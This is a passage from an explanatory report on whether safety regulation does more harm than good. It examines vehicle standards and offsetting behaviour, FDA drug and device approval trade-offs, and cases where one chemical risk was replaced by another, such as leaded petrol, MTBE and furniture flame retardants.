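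Newer devices look considerably better, even in work by the same economists. Maheshri, Winston and Yidi Wu studied driver-assistance systems, which include automatic emergency braking. Manufacturers introduced these systems at different times on different versions of otherwise identical cars, so the researchers could compare the accident records of cars with and without them, including cars that never crashed. The systems reduced accidents of all kinds by 11 to 14 percent and fatal single-vehicle accidents by about a third, and these figures include the effect of any riskier driving.

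Maheshri and Winston nonetheless oppose NHTSA's 2024 rule requiring automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks by 2029. They argue that the agency relied on crash data and track tests, which exaggerate the benefit, and that the system costs $500 to $2,000 per vehicle. One simulation suggested that the system could cut pedestrians' risk of death by up to 85 percent. The system works, but they could still be right that its benefit is exaggerated, and whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how large that benefit is.

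### How NHTSA counts lives saved

NHTSA's totals for lives saved are far larger than any in the studies of offsetting. Kahane estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. He used the same kind of engineering estimate as in the earlier seat-belt example, but applied it to many devices, removing them one at a time in the calculation.

His example is 381 belted drivers who died in head-on collisions with other vehicles, in cars with airbags and energy-absorbing steering columns. NHTSA's evaluations found that airbags cut the risk of death for such drivers by 25.3 percent, so without airbags 510 would have died (381 ÷ 0.747). Belts cut the risk by 42 percent, so without airbags or belts 879 would have died. If the cars had also had the rigid steering columns of 1960, the number would have been 1,000. Together, the three devices saved 619 lives.

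| Technology | Lives saved in 2012 | Lives saved, 1960–2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seat belts | 15,485 | 329,715 |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 2,407 | 79,989 |
| Frontal airbags | 2,930 | 42,856 |
| Improved door locks | 1,127 | 42,135 |
| Safer instrument panels and interior padding | 1,350 | 34,477 |
| Side-impact protection | 1,512 | 32,288 |
| Electronic stability control | 1,362 | 6,169 |

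(Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. It was still rare on the road in 2012. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011-2015* gives 1,949 lives for 2015.)

The total for all devices doesn't depend on the order in which Kahane removed them, but each device's share does. NHTSA calculated its official figure for seat belts in 2012, 12,174 lives saved, by removing only the belts.

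Kahane acknowledges that his estimate of 613,501 lives saved is based on the assumption that people would have driven the same way without the equipment, so it largely leaves out any riskier driving the equipment may have encouraged. He adds that if deaths had kept rising, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, which would have prevented some of them. Both points suggest that the estimate is too high.

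But riskier driving can't plausibly have cancelled most of the safety gain. Kahane estimates that the safety equipment in cars on the road in 2012 cut an occupant's risk of dying by 56 percent. To offset that completely, drivers would need to have 2.3 times as many potentially fatal crashes per mile as they would in 1960 cars, and they would presumably hit far more pedestrians. Instead, American pedestrian deaths fell by about a third between 1975 and 2012. People may have walked less, and roads and medical care improved, but such a large increase in dangerous driving would still be hard to miss.

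Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, extended the count to 2019, for a total of more than 860,000 lives saved since 1968. They attribute 552,174 of these to federal standards and the rest to equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily. NHTSA's press release announcing the research, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, attributes all 860,000 to the standards.

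Even the lower figure depends on how quickly manufacturers would have acted by themselves. Electronic stability control was already in 20 percent of new cars and 49 percent of new light trucks in 2007, five years before every new vehicle had to have it. The lives saved by belts are also due partly to state laws, not only to the federal standards. In Kahane's series, annual lives saved more than doubled between 1984 and 1988, mainly because state laws led more people to use the belts already in their cars.

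### What the standards cost

NHTSA measures many of the costs by having contractors take cars apart and price the safety components, as Simons (2017) describes. Kahane's *Cost per life saved by the federal motor vehicle safety standards* put the cost at $544,482 per life saved in 2002, based on $11.4 billion of equipment and 20,851 lives. For 2019, Simons and colleagues estimate that the equipment saved 40,099 lives and cost $38 billion, including fuel to carry the extra weight. That is about $950,000 per life, not counting the equipment's effect on injuries.

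For the whole period from 1968 to 2019, the costs and benefits that they attribute to the federal standards, in 2019 dollars, are:

| Measure of benefits | Benefits | Costs | Offset share at which costs equal benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Including the value of life and health | $10.9 trillion | $586 billion | 95% |
| Only economic losses, such as medical bills and lost work | $2.3 trillion | $586 billion | 74% |

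The last column applies the offset formula to these totals. If riskier driving cancelled half the benefits, the standards would still be worth about nine times their cost on the first measure and almost twice their cost on the second. They would fail a cost-benefit test only if offsetting were nearly as complete as Peltzman believed. The costs exclude publicity campaigns for belts and the inconvenience of wearing them, but these would have to be enormous to change the result on the first measure.

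This is strong evidence that the standards' combined benefits exceeded their costs, but not that every standard was worthwhile. Simons and colleagues did not assess individual standards, and seat belts account for more than half of the lives saved in Kahane's earlier total. A few very good standards could easily produce a good overall result even if some others were poor.

### When airbags killed children

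Frontal airbags caused some deaths, though not by changing how people drove. Because a bag has to inflate in a fraction of a second and the original standard required it to protect an unbelted adult-sized dummy, manufacturers fitted powerful bags. In a minor crash, these could kill a child or small adult sitting close to one. By 2008, investigators had linked nearly 300 deaths to airbags, and most of the victims were children.

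NHTSA changed the test in 1997 so that manufacturers could use less forceful airbags, and it later required designs that adapt to the size of the person in the seat. Officials also urged parents to put children in the back. Kahane writes that some designs from before 2007 were especially risky for children aged 12 and under, while nearly everyone older benefits. He estimates that airbags had saved 42,856 lives by the end of 2012, more than a hundred times the number they had killed. On these figures, the rule did not increase deaths overall, but early passenger airbags made children in the front seat less safe.

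NHTSA's method of forecasting benefits makes it easy to overlook a danger like this. Aiken and Brumbaugh write in *Assessing Risk, Effectiveness, and Benefits in Transportation Regulation* that the agency multiplies the number of people who died in the relevant type of crash by the share of those deaths that the device should prevent, and then by the value of a statistical life. The share often comes from crash tests, simulations or expert judgment. Deaths that a new device will cause are not in the historical record, so analysts have to think of them separately.

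Forecasts of the lives airbags will save also depend on belt use. In Kahane's example, belts reduce driver deaths from 879 to 510, and airbags then save 129 of those 510 drivers. If nobody wore a belt and airbags were equally effective, they would save 222. A forecast that assumed nobody would wear a belt would therefore overstate the lives saved by airbags by about 70 percent if everyone did, even if drivers took no more risks and the airbags worked as expected.

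Mannering and Winston found in 1995 that motorists were on average willing to pay what an airbag cost, and that manufacturers were steadily adding airbags to the cars whose buyers would pay for them. Congress still required airbags for both the driver and front passenger from 1998. The requirement may mainly have sped up adoption and extended it to buyers who valued airbags less, so its costs and benefits were both smaller than those of airbags as a whole.

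### Vehicle rules with little measured benefit

Some vehicle rules seem to have saved very few lives. During the 2000s, for example, NHTSA phased in a tougher test for fuel leaks after rear-end collisions, which was meant to prevent deaths from fire. Kahane estimates that the test saved nine lives in 2012 and 26 in total. The annual number should grow as older cars leave the road, but such deaths are rare, so the rule has to be cheap to be worthwhile.

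Periodic inspections are a more expensive example. Many governments require owners to have their cars checked regularly, at their own expense, for faults such as worn brakes. In Norway, Fosser tested this with a lottery much like those for workplace inspections, and published the results in 1992. He randomly assigned about 204,000 cars to annual inspections, a single inspection or none. The inspected cars were in better condition afterwards, but they had no fewer accidents. With so many cars, the experiment should have detected a large benefit. Perhaps mechanical faults cause few accidents, in which case the engineering reduction is close to zero. Or perhaps drivers already allow for bad brakes and stop doing so once a garage has fixed them, in which case the offset share is close to one.

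## Drug approval: harm prevented and treatment delayed

Carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, but drug companies can't sell a new drug until the FDA has accepted evidence that it is safe and effective. This system is called approval regulation, and some people want a similar one for AI. The required tests keep dangerous and useless drugs off the market, but they also keep good drugs from patients, sometimes for years, and some of those patients die. Drug approval is therefore one of the likelier kinds of safety regulation to do more harm than good, and *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) argues that the FDA "kills and harms, on net".

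A 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs work very probably reduced the number of new drugs, but nobody has shown convincingly that it caused more deaths than it prevented. Faster reviews since 1992 gave patients earlier access to many drugs, though the harm from a single dangerous drug may have offset much of the benefit.

### Two kinds of mistake

A regulator can err by approving a harmful or useless drug, or by delaying or rejecting a good one. In statistics, approving a drug that doesn't work is a Type I error, and rejecting one that works is a Type II error. As Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) point out in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, a regulator could avoid Type I errors by rejecting every drug, but it would then reject every drug that works, so it has to balance the two errors.

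The victims of delayed approval are hard to identify. When an approved drug causes an unusual injury, doctors can often trace it to the drug, and the patients can complain to journalists and Congress. A patient who dies for lack of an unapproved drug may never have heard of it, and the death certificate will list only the disease. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one. But some victims of bad drugs are just as hard to identify. A drug that raises the risk of heart attacks, which are common anyway, can kill thousands of people without their doctors suspecting it.

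Suppose a new drug will save 1,000 lives a year if it is as good as it looks. There is some chance that it is actually harmful, in which case it would kill 4,000 people a year, and doctors would take three years to find out. The regulator can approve it now or require two more years of tests, which would reveal the truth. If the drug is good, the tests cost 2,000 lives. If it is harmful, they prevent 12,000 deaths. On average, the tests save lives if:

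chance of harm × 12,000 > (1 − chance of harm) × 2,000

This is true when the chance of harm is above one in seven, or about 14 percent. The table shows how the break-even chance moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Lives lost to delay if the drug is good | Deaths prevented if it is harmful | Break-even chance of harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 2,000 | 12,000 | 14% |
| Tests take one year, not two | 1,000 | 12,000 | 8% |
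| Drug would save only 100 lives a year | 200 | 12,000 | 1.6% |
| Doctors would notice the harm after one year | 2,000 | 4,000 | 33% |

Long tests are easiest to justify for a drug that adds little to existing treatments, and hardest to justify when the disease is deadly and doctors would notice any harm quickly.

The example leaves out some harms and benefits of testing. Expensive tests can stop a company from developing a drug at all, so patients never get it, rather than getting it two years late. Tests also screen out drugs that are safe but don't work, which patients might otherwise take instead of an effective treatment.

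### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans. Congress responded in 1938 with a law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA had at most 180 days to object, and companies didn't have to show that the drug worked.

Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, most of them in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the drug's reviewer at the FDA, used the 1938 law to keep it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence of safety until news of the deformities arrived from Europe. Some American patients still received the drug from doctors who were testing it, since the law hardly regulated experimental use.

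Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on a different problem, expensive new drugs of doubtful value. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Congress would have acted on it without thalidomide. The resulting 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a new drug was effective for its claimed use, removed the time limit on the FDA's decision, and gave the agency control over clinical trials.

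Thalidomide is therefore strong evidence for testing drugs for safety before sale, which the law already required. It is much weaker evidence for requiring proof of effectiveness, although larger effectiveness trials can also reveal side effects.

### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

Two years before his study of car safety, Peltzman studied whether the 1962 amendments had been good for patients. An average of 41.5 drugs based on a new chemical compound reached the American market each year from 1951 to 1962, compared with 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many would have been introduced without the amendments, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to relate the number of new drugs to the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. This model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole decline to the amendments.

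A fall in the number of new drugs would be good for patients if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had been fooling doctors, sales of new drugs should have fallen as doctors learned the truth. But new drugs from 1960–62 had 8.3 percent of prescriptions in their categories a year after introduction and the same share after four years. Their relative price fell slightly, and from this he calculated that patients had wasted only about $0.4 million in the first year on drugs that disappointed them.

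Peltzman then estimated how much more than the price patients would have paid for the missing drugs. After he subtracted the waste, the benefits to patients from each year's new drugs had a present value of $491 million before 1962 and $82 million after, scaled to the drug market of 1970. The law therefore cost patients about $400 million a year, or $330 million if a drug's benefits last only 15 years. He compared this to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on prescriptions.

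Even if these figures are right, they don't show that the law backfired. Peltzman measured the benefits of drugs in money, and his article leaves out the law's effects on safety. His result supports the claim that the law cost more than it was worth. (According to a review in Reason, his longer 1972 study did consider the benefit of preventing a disaster like thalidomide through two more years of testing.)

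Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress passed the amendments. If the number would have stayed at 27 without the amendments, the later average of 16.1 was a fall of 40 percent, not 61 percent. Peltzman's model explains the early drop and predicts a recovery, but the prediction is uncertain because the model uses only 15 years of data.

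New drugs also seem to have become scarcer abroad. Peltzman cites data from the pharmacologist William Wardell showing that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Combined with Peltzman's American counts, these ratios imply that British introductions fell by roughly a quarter. If American introductions had fallen by the same proportion, they would have gone from about 44 a year to 33, but they fell to about 15. On this rough comparison, about a third of the American decline had causes that both countries shared, and the amendments could explain the rest. Their share could be larger, because British companies that hoped to sell in the United States also had to satisfy the FDA.

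### Could doctors tell which drugs worked?

Peltzman's estimate of the waste on ineffective drugs is harder to defend than his estimate of the decline in new drugs. The 1962 law also applied to drugs already on sale, and the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review them. By 1984 the agency had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective for their claimed uses. Many had been sold for decades, so doctors' experience had not driven them off the market.

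The two results partly concern different drugs. Peltzman's main figures cover only new chemical compounds, while most new products before 1962 were combinations or copies of existing drugs. He acknowledged that this might matter, because the American Medical Association was very critical of combinations. Using the association's reviews, he classified 16 of 80 new compounds from 1960–62 as possibly ineffective or poor value, but only 9 of 94 from 1964–70, which gives the law some support. But he argued that even on this pessimistic count, waste offset only about a third of the benefits of new drugs before 1962, and a similar share afterwards.

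His calculation depends on doctors and patients learning within four years whether a drug works. They often can't, because many patients would have recovered or died whether or not they took the drug. In the 1980s American doctors commonly gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack, since such heartbeats can precede sudden death. Doctors learned that two of these drugs more than doubled the death rate only when researchers compared them with a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 taking the placebo.

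The heart drugs had FDA approval for more serious rhythm disorders, and doctors had also prescribed them to patients with mild ones. Prescribing an approved drug for a use the FDA hasn't approved is called off-label prescribing. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* treats it as a largely unregulated market and counts its record as evidence that the FDA does net harm. But every drug in that market has already passed the FDA's tests for some other use, so its record can't show what would happen if companies sold drugs without any tests.

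### The drug lag

By the 1970s critics were complaining of a "drug lag", in which new drugs reached Americans years after they reached patients in Britain and elsewhere. In a 1985 article for the Cato Institute, Dale Gieringer reported that the cost of developing a drug had risen to about $24 million by 1976, at least ten times as much as in the early 1960s. Development took most of a decade, up from a couple of years. He estimated that FDA delay lost 21,000 to 120,000 lives a decade, and that the agency's greater caution relative to foreign regulators saved 5,000 to 10,000.

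If those numbers are right, the FDA's extra caution did more harm than good. The best-known case is beta blockers, which slow the heart and reduce the risk of dying after a heart attack. Wardell estimated in the 1970s that one of them, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. The FDA first approved a beta blocker for this purpose, timolol, in 1981. Multiplying 10,000 lives by several years of delay gives a death toll in the tens of thousands.

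That multiplication assumes that the evidence was already good enough to justify approval. Several trials in the 1970s were encouraging, but the large Norwegian trial that established timolol's benefit appeared in April 1981, and the FDA approved the drug that November. The multiplication also assumes that doctors would have prescribed the drugs to everyone who could benefit, but many eligible patients were still not getting a beta blocker in the mid-1990s. American doctors could also already prescribe another beta blocker, propranolol, off-label, so the treatment was not entirely unavailable before approval.

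These assumptions can change the answer greatly. If a drug is approved five years late and full use would save 10,000 lives a year, the delay causes 50,000 deaths. If only 30 percent of eligible patients would have taken the drug, and the evidence was convincing for only one of the five years, the delay causes 3,000. That is still a serious loss, but it no longer exceeds Gieringer's estimate of the benefits of caution.

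Practolol damaged some patients' eyes and caused scarring inside the abdomen. This harm came to light only after many people had taken the drug, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. An estimate of the lives that a foreign drug would have saved should subtract the harm it would have done. Practolol might still have prevented more deaths than it caused, but patients would have done better with a safer beta blocker.

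### Faster reviews after 1992

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees for reviewing their applications. In return, the agency agreed to deadlines, which are now six months for drugs that offer an important advance and ten months for most others. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Researchers can use this change to study what patients gained and lost from faster reviews.

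In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. To estimate the harm, they attributed to faster reviews all the harm from drugs that the FDA approved under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons, and assumed that those drugs had helped nobody. Even with these assumptions, the estimated loss was about 56,000 life-years.

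Philipson and colleagues estimated the gain indirectly, rather than by counting patients who lived longer. They used drug sales to estimate the money value of earlier access, then converted that value into life-years. Their estimate of the loss, which they called "an extreme upper bound", was probably far too low because it relied on side effects that patients, doctors and companies reported to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported.

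This matters most for the painkiller Vioxx, which was on sale from 1999 to 2004 and raised the risk of heart attacks. The reports imply about 1,350 deaths. David Graham and colleagues instead compared heart attacks among Californians taking Vioxx with those among people taking similar painkillers, and their results imply about 39,000 to 62,000 deaths nationally. If each death meant the loss of 16.2 years of life, as Philipson and colleagues assumed, the total loss was roughly 630,000 to 1 million life-years, at least twice their highest estimate of the gain from faster review. An FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate as the product of a mathematical model. That criticism is partly fair, because Graham applied the Californian risk to prescriptions nationwide.

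Faster review lost more life-years than it gained if it was responsible for all the harm from Vioxx, but a slower review might have approved the drug too. If a slower review had only kept Vioxx off the market for the first of its five years, and sales were steady, it would have prevented a fifth of the loss. That is about 125,000 to 200,000 life-years, which is close to the lower estimate of the gain from faster review. Whether faster review did more good than harm therefore depends heavily on what the FDA would otherwise have done about Vioxx.

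Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn suspected that officials cut corners when a deadline was near, so they compared drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadlines with other drugs. After the FDA pointed out errors in their data, they revised the figures, which cover approvals from 1993 to 2005. Of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15 percent were later withdrawn or had to carry the FDA's most serious warning, compared with 5 percent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*.

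Those percentages come to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so reclassifying a few drugs would change the result substantially. The comparison also has a selection problem, because officials can approve easy cases early, while drugs with worrying side effects are more likely to take until the deadline. The trade publication AJMC reports a later study of 260 treatments in which those with reviews of more than 400 days also had safety actions sooner, as expected if riskier drugs take longer to review.

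Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, extended the analysis to more years and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. They suggest that officials had too little time as the deadline approached to discuss warnings and plans for managing risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and accounted for other possible causes, and found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was no longer statistically significant. The FDA has an interest in this conclusion, and Nardinelli was one of its economists, but the objection about hard cases is a good one. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that deadlines could be beneficial overall even if they cause some mistakes.

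The clearest case for speed is the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines during the 2020 emergency. *Peltzman Revisited* concludes that it had "unprecedented net benefits". The vaccines would save so many lives a year that even a short delay would have led to many deaths. The companies had also tested them on tens of thousands of people, which made a common serious harm unlikely.

### Approving first and confirming later

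Since 1992 the FDA has also been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must later confirm that patients live longer or feel better. This reduces delay, but patients may spend years taking drugs that turn out not to help. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff reported in 2024 that of 46 cancer treatments with accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017, only 20 had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial after more than five years.

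The other 26 were not necessarily useless, since some of the trials were unfinished or had measured something else. But a system that approves drugs first depends on someone finishing the trials and on the FDA acting on the results. Other fast routes also seem to carry more risk. In the study AJMC describes, drugs the FDA had designated as breakthroughs reached their first safety action in about a tenth of the time other drugs took. Closer monitoring might explain some of the difference.

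### How much evidence to require

The standard statistical test for a new drug allows a 2.5 percent chance that a drug with no effect will pass. Montazerhodjat and Lo argue against using the same threshold for every disease, because the relative harm of approving an ineffective drug and rejecting an effective one varies between diseases. A patient with advanced pancreatic cancer will probably die soon without an effective drug, so trying a useless one does relatively little harm. Side effects matter more when the disease is milder.

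Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat used data on the burden of each disease to put a cost on each kind of error, then calculated the trial size and threshold that would minimise the expected cost. Their published version (2019) put the best threshold at 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the standard one, and at 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer, which is stricter than the standard. The 2015 version gives 16.6 percent for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1 percent for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

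A looser approval threshold lets through many useless drugs if most candidates don't work. Suppose companies test 100 drugs, of which 10 work, in trials large enough to detect 80 percent of the good ones at the usual threshold. The regulator would approve about 8 good drugs and 2 useless ones. With a threshold of 25 percent and trials of the same size, it would approve nearly all 10 good drugs and about 22 useless ones. The looser threshold is worthwhile only if missing a good drug is more than about ten times as bad as approving a useless one. It might be worthwhile for pancreatic cancer, but doctors would then have to choose among 32 approved drugs, about two-thirds of them useless.

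These thresholds come from a decision model, not from a study of what happened to patients. In one respect they may understate how cautious the FDA has been, because it has traditionally asked for two successful trials, though it often accepts one for serious diseases. An ineffective drug has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two trials (0.025 × 0.025).

### Medical devices

Governments have regulated medical devices in more varied ways than drugs, which makes comparisons easier. For many years the European Union required companies to show that a device was safe, while the FDA also required evidence that high-risk devices were effective. European patients therefore got many devices earlier than American patients did, but with less evidence that they worked.

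Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied this difference using stents, small tubes that hold open a blocked artery. Testing delays a stent and costs money, but doctors learn from it which stents are good. Grennan and Town built a model of the market to weigh these effects, and found that the American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one, while the European policy was too lax. In a post for the LSE, they estimated that the best trial length was at least 16 to 17 months longer than the old European requirement. The EU has since tightened its rules. They warn against carelessly applying the result to other products.

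Stronger evidence for lighter regulation comes from devices that were already familiar. The FDA puts devices in three classes by risk. Class III devices generally need full approval, most Class II devices need only a simpler review, and most Class I devices need no review. The agency has moved some types of device to a lower class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) compared these with types that stayed in their class and found that lighter regulation led to more and better inventions, more new companies and lower prices for medical procedures.

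In comments on an earlier version of the study, Fiedler reports that after devices moved from Class III to Class II, patents rose by 15 a year from a base of 8, and new devices by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5. Fiedler describes the evidence on safety as showing "mixed signs". In the 2025 version, severe adverse events did not increase, and they fell for mature technologies and where companies faced more legal liability.

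Safety might improve under lighter regulation because companies are more exposed to lawsuits. American courts block many claims against the makers of devices with full FDA approval, so a company whose device moves to Class II loses some of that protection. New competitors may also bring out safer designs.

The FDA chose which device types to move, and it presumably chose those that had proved safe. In an earlier summary, Rogers found that adverse events fell most for the riskiest of these types, and suggested that lighter rules for the remaining Class II devices could be worth up to $55 billion a year. That estimate extrapolates a long way from types the FDA thought it could safely release. It also doesn't apply to new and dangerous technologies, for which Rogers considers the case for regulation before sale compelling. The stent study is consistent with that view, since doctors knew much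 less about a new stent than about a device used for decades.

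## Chemical rules and the replacement of one risk by another

When a government restricts a chemical, the firms that used it usually replace it, so the restriction makes people safer only if the replacement is less dangerous. Replacing one hazardous chemical with another is the most common form of risk transfer in chemical regulation. It has undermined some well-known rules, including a California fire standard for furniture that may have done more harm than good. But the removal of lead from petrol also depended on substitutes, and it was one of the most successful safety measures any government has taken.

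### How a danger moves from one product to another

A ban or limit makes a product unavailable or more expensive. Some of its users switch to a substitute, and the rest do without. Suppose a solvent makes 100 workers ill each year, and 80 percent of the work continues with a substitute after a ban. If the substitute is half as dangerous, 40 workers still fall ill and the ban prevents 60 illnesses. If it is just as dangerous, the ban prevents only 20. In general:

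Illnesses after the rule = illnesses before × share that switches × danger of the substitute relative to the original

The rule increases overall risk only if the share of use that switches to the substitute, multiplied by the substitute's danger relative to the original, is more than one. With 80 percent switching, the substitute would have to be more than 1.25 times as dangerous as the original. A full count would also include any protection people lose by going without a product such as a disinfectant.

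Regulators often have to guess how dangerous a substitute is, because researchers tend to study a chemical only after years of wide use. Firms also tend to choose a substitute that is chemically similar to the original because it works in the same equipment, but it may be harmful in the same way.

Bisphenol A (BPA), used in hard clear plastics and food-can linings, can mimic the hormone oestrogen. By 2012 Canada, the European Union and the United States had banned it from baby bottles. Many makers of "BPA-free" products switched to bisphenol S or bisphenol F, which have a very similar structure. In 2015 Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed 32 studies, most of them on cells, and found that the substitutes' hormonal effects were broadly as strong as BPA's.

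This suggests that replacing BPA with its relatives achieved little, but not that it made anyone worse off. Regulators disagree about how harmful BPA is at everyday doses. In 2023 Europe's food safety authority cut the daily intake it considers safe by a factor of 20,000, while the FDA had judged typical exposure to be safe. The EU's 2024 ban on BPA in food packaging also restricts other hazardous bisphenols, which makes it harder to replace BPA with them.

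### Leaded petrol

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it was the cheapest way to raise octane, which stops fuel from igniting too early in the engine. Car exhaust then spread the lead, which lowers children's intelligence and raises adults' blood pressure. The EPA first acted to protect catalytic converters rather than health. New cars from the 1975 model year had converters to clean their exhaust, and lead ruins them, so the agency required these cars to use unleaded petrol.

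Limits on how much lead refiners could add to petrol followed in 1979. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) describes how the Reagan administration considered relaxing these limits, then tightened them after new evidence on health appeared. The limit fell from 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol in 1982 to 0.5 in 1985 and 0.1 in 1986. A complete ban took effect in 1996.

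The EPA forecast that the 0.1-gram limit would cost refiners $608 million in 1986, in 1983 prices. It expected savings of about $600 million on medical care and remedial schooling for children, $1.1 billion on car maintenance and fuel, and $222 million from lower emissions of other pollutants. It also expected more than $5 billion in benefits from lower blood pressure in middle-aged men. The evidence on blood pressure was the newest, but the other forecast benefits alone were about three times the cost.

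National surveys of blood lead later confirmed that exposure had fallen. The average fell by 37 percent between early 1976 and early 1980, closely following the amount of lead sold in petrol. Among Americans aged 1 to 74, it fell from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to 2.8 by 1988–91. Some of this fall had other causes, such as food companies stopping the use of lead solder in cans. *Positive outcomes from U.S. lead regulations* finds that children born in the last two decades are much less exposed than earlier generations, though the improvement is uneven across demographic groups.

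According to Newell and Rogers, the limits on refiners account for about 36 percent of the reduction in lead use between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons. Most of the rest came from drivers replacing old cars with ones that needed unleaded petrol, a result of the earlier EPA rule.

Stock-car racing later provided a test of the health effects, because the ban didn't apply to racing fuel. Alex Hollingsworth and Ivan Rudik found that after the racing organisation NASCAR switched to unleaded fuel in 2007, the share of children with high levels of lead in their blood and the death rate among elderly people fell near its tracks, relative to places farther away.

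The EPA kept costs down by letting refiners trade lead credits. Small refineries often lacked the equipment to raise octane in other ways, so removing lead cost them more. From late 1982, a refinery that used less lead than the limit allowed could sell the difference as credits. Suppose two refineries each make 100 million gallons of gasoline under a limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon. If one uses 0.9 grams per gallon and the other 1.3, the first can sell credits for 20 million grams to the second, and their average still meets the limit. At the early price of under one cent a gram, the second refinery pays less than $200,000 and can put off buying new equipment.

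From 1985 refiners could also save credits for later. They saved 10.6 billion grams' worth, more than the EPA had expected, which let them cut lead early and spread out their investment. Trading grew from 7 percent of the lead refiners used in 1983 to more than half in 1987. The EPA didn't collect prices, so researchers can only estimate the savings, which were probably hundreds of millions of dollars.

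Trading also made the rule harder to enforce. Because the limit applied to each gallon, fuel sellers could create credits by diluting leaded petrol with alcohol. About 600 of these sellers were reporting trades by early 1986, often with errors, and some may have sold invalid credits and disappeared before the EPA noticed.

### From lead to MTBE

Refiners replaced about two-thirds of the octane lost in the final phase by changing how they processed oil. Additives, including MTBE, supplied the other third. MTBE use grew much further after 1990, when Congress required petrol in the smoggiest cities to contain a minimum amount of oxygen, which MTBE supplied cheaply.

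MTBE dissolves easily in water and breaks down slowly, so leaks from underground fuel tanks carried it into wells. In 1996 Santa Monica, California, had to close wells that supplied about half of its drinking water. In 1999 an expert panel told the EPA that 5 to 10 percent of drinking water supplies in areas that used a lot of these additives contained detectable MTBE. The panel recommended greatly reducing MTBE use. Congress dropped the oxygen requirement in 2005, and refiners switched to ethanol.

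The harm from MTBE seems to have been mainly financial, as towns lost wells and had to pay to clean them up. In most affected supplies, the concentration was well below the level that worried health officials, and people tend to notice MTBE at very low doses because it makes water taste of turpentine. Even if the lead rule caused all of this pollution, the pollution would barely reduce the health gains from removing lead.

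The oxygen requirement itself looks much worse. The National Research Council concluded in 1999 that adding oxygen to petrol did little to reduce smog. Congress had also set limits on emissions, but refiners that could meet them without an oxygen additive still had to use one.

### Flame retardants in furniture

From 1975, California required the foam in upholstered furniture to withstand a small flame for 12 seconds. Manufacturers met this standard by adding flame retardants, and many sold the same furniture across the country. The main retardants were PBDEs, brominated chemicals that escape into house dust and build up in the body. A 2017 review led by Juleen Lam found that children whose exposure was ten times as high had IQs about 3.7 points lower (plausible range 0.8 to 6.6). These were correlations, so other differences between families could explain part of the gap.

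The American producer of the main PBDE mixture for foam stopped making it at the end of 2004, and furniture makers turned to other flame retardants. One was chlorinated tris, which clothing manufacturers had stopped using in children's pyjamas in the 1970s after tests suggested that it damaged DNA. Heather Stapleton and colleagues tested foam from 102 American couches and found chlorinated tris in 24 percent of those bought before 2005 and 52 percent of those bought later.

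The retardants seem to have done little to prevent deaths from fire. A couch's cover usually catches fire first, and by the time the foam ignites it is exposed to a much larger flame than the one in the test. When the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) burned furniture containing treated and untreated foam, it found no practically significant difference in safety. In 2013 California replaced the flame test with one based on smouldering cigarettes, which furniture can pass without retardants. Congress made the new test a national standard in 2020.

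California's fire-safety rule for couches is one of the more plausible cases of a safety rule backfiring, because if it prevented almost no fire deaths, even modest harm from the chemicals used to meet it would outweigh the benefit. But nobody has measured either effect across the population. Comparing California with other states wouldn't help much, since people elsewhere were buying the same couches.

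### Who has to show that a chemical is safe

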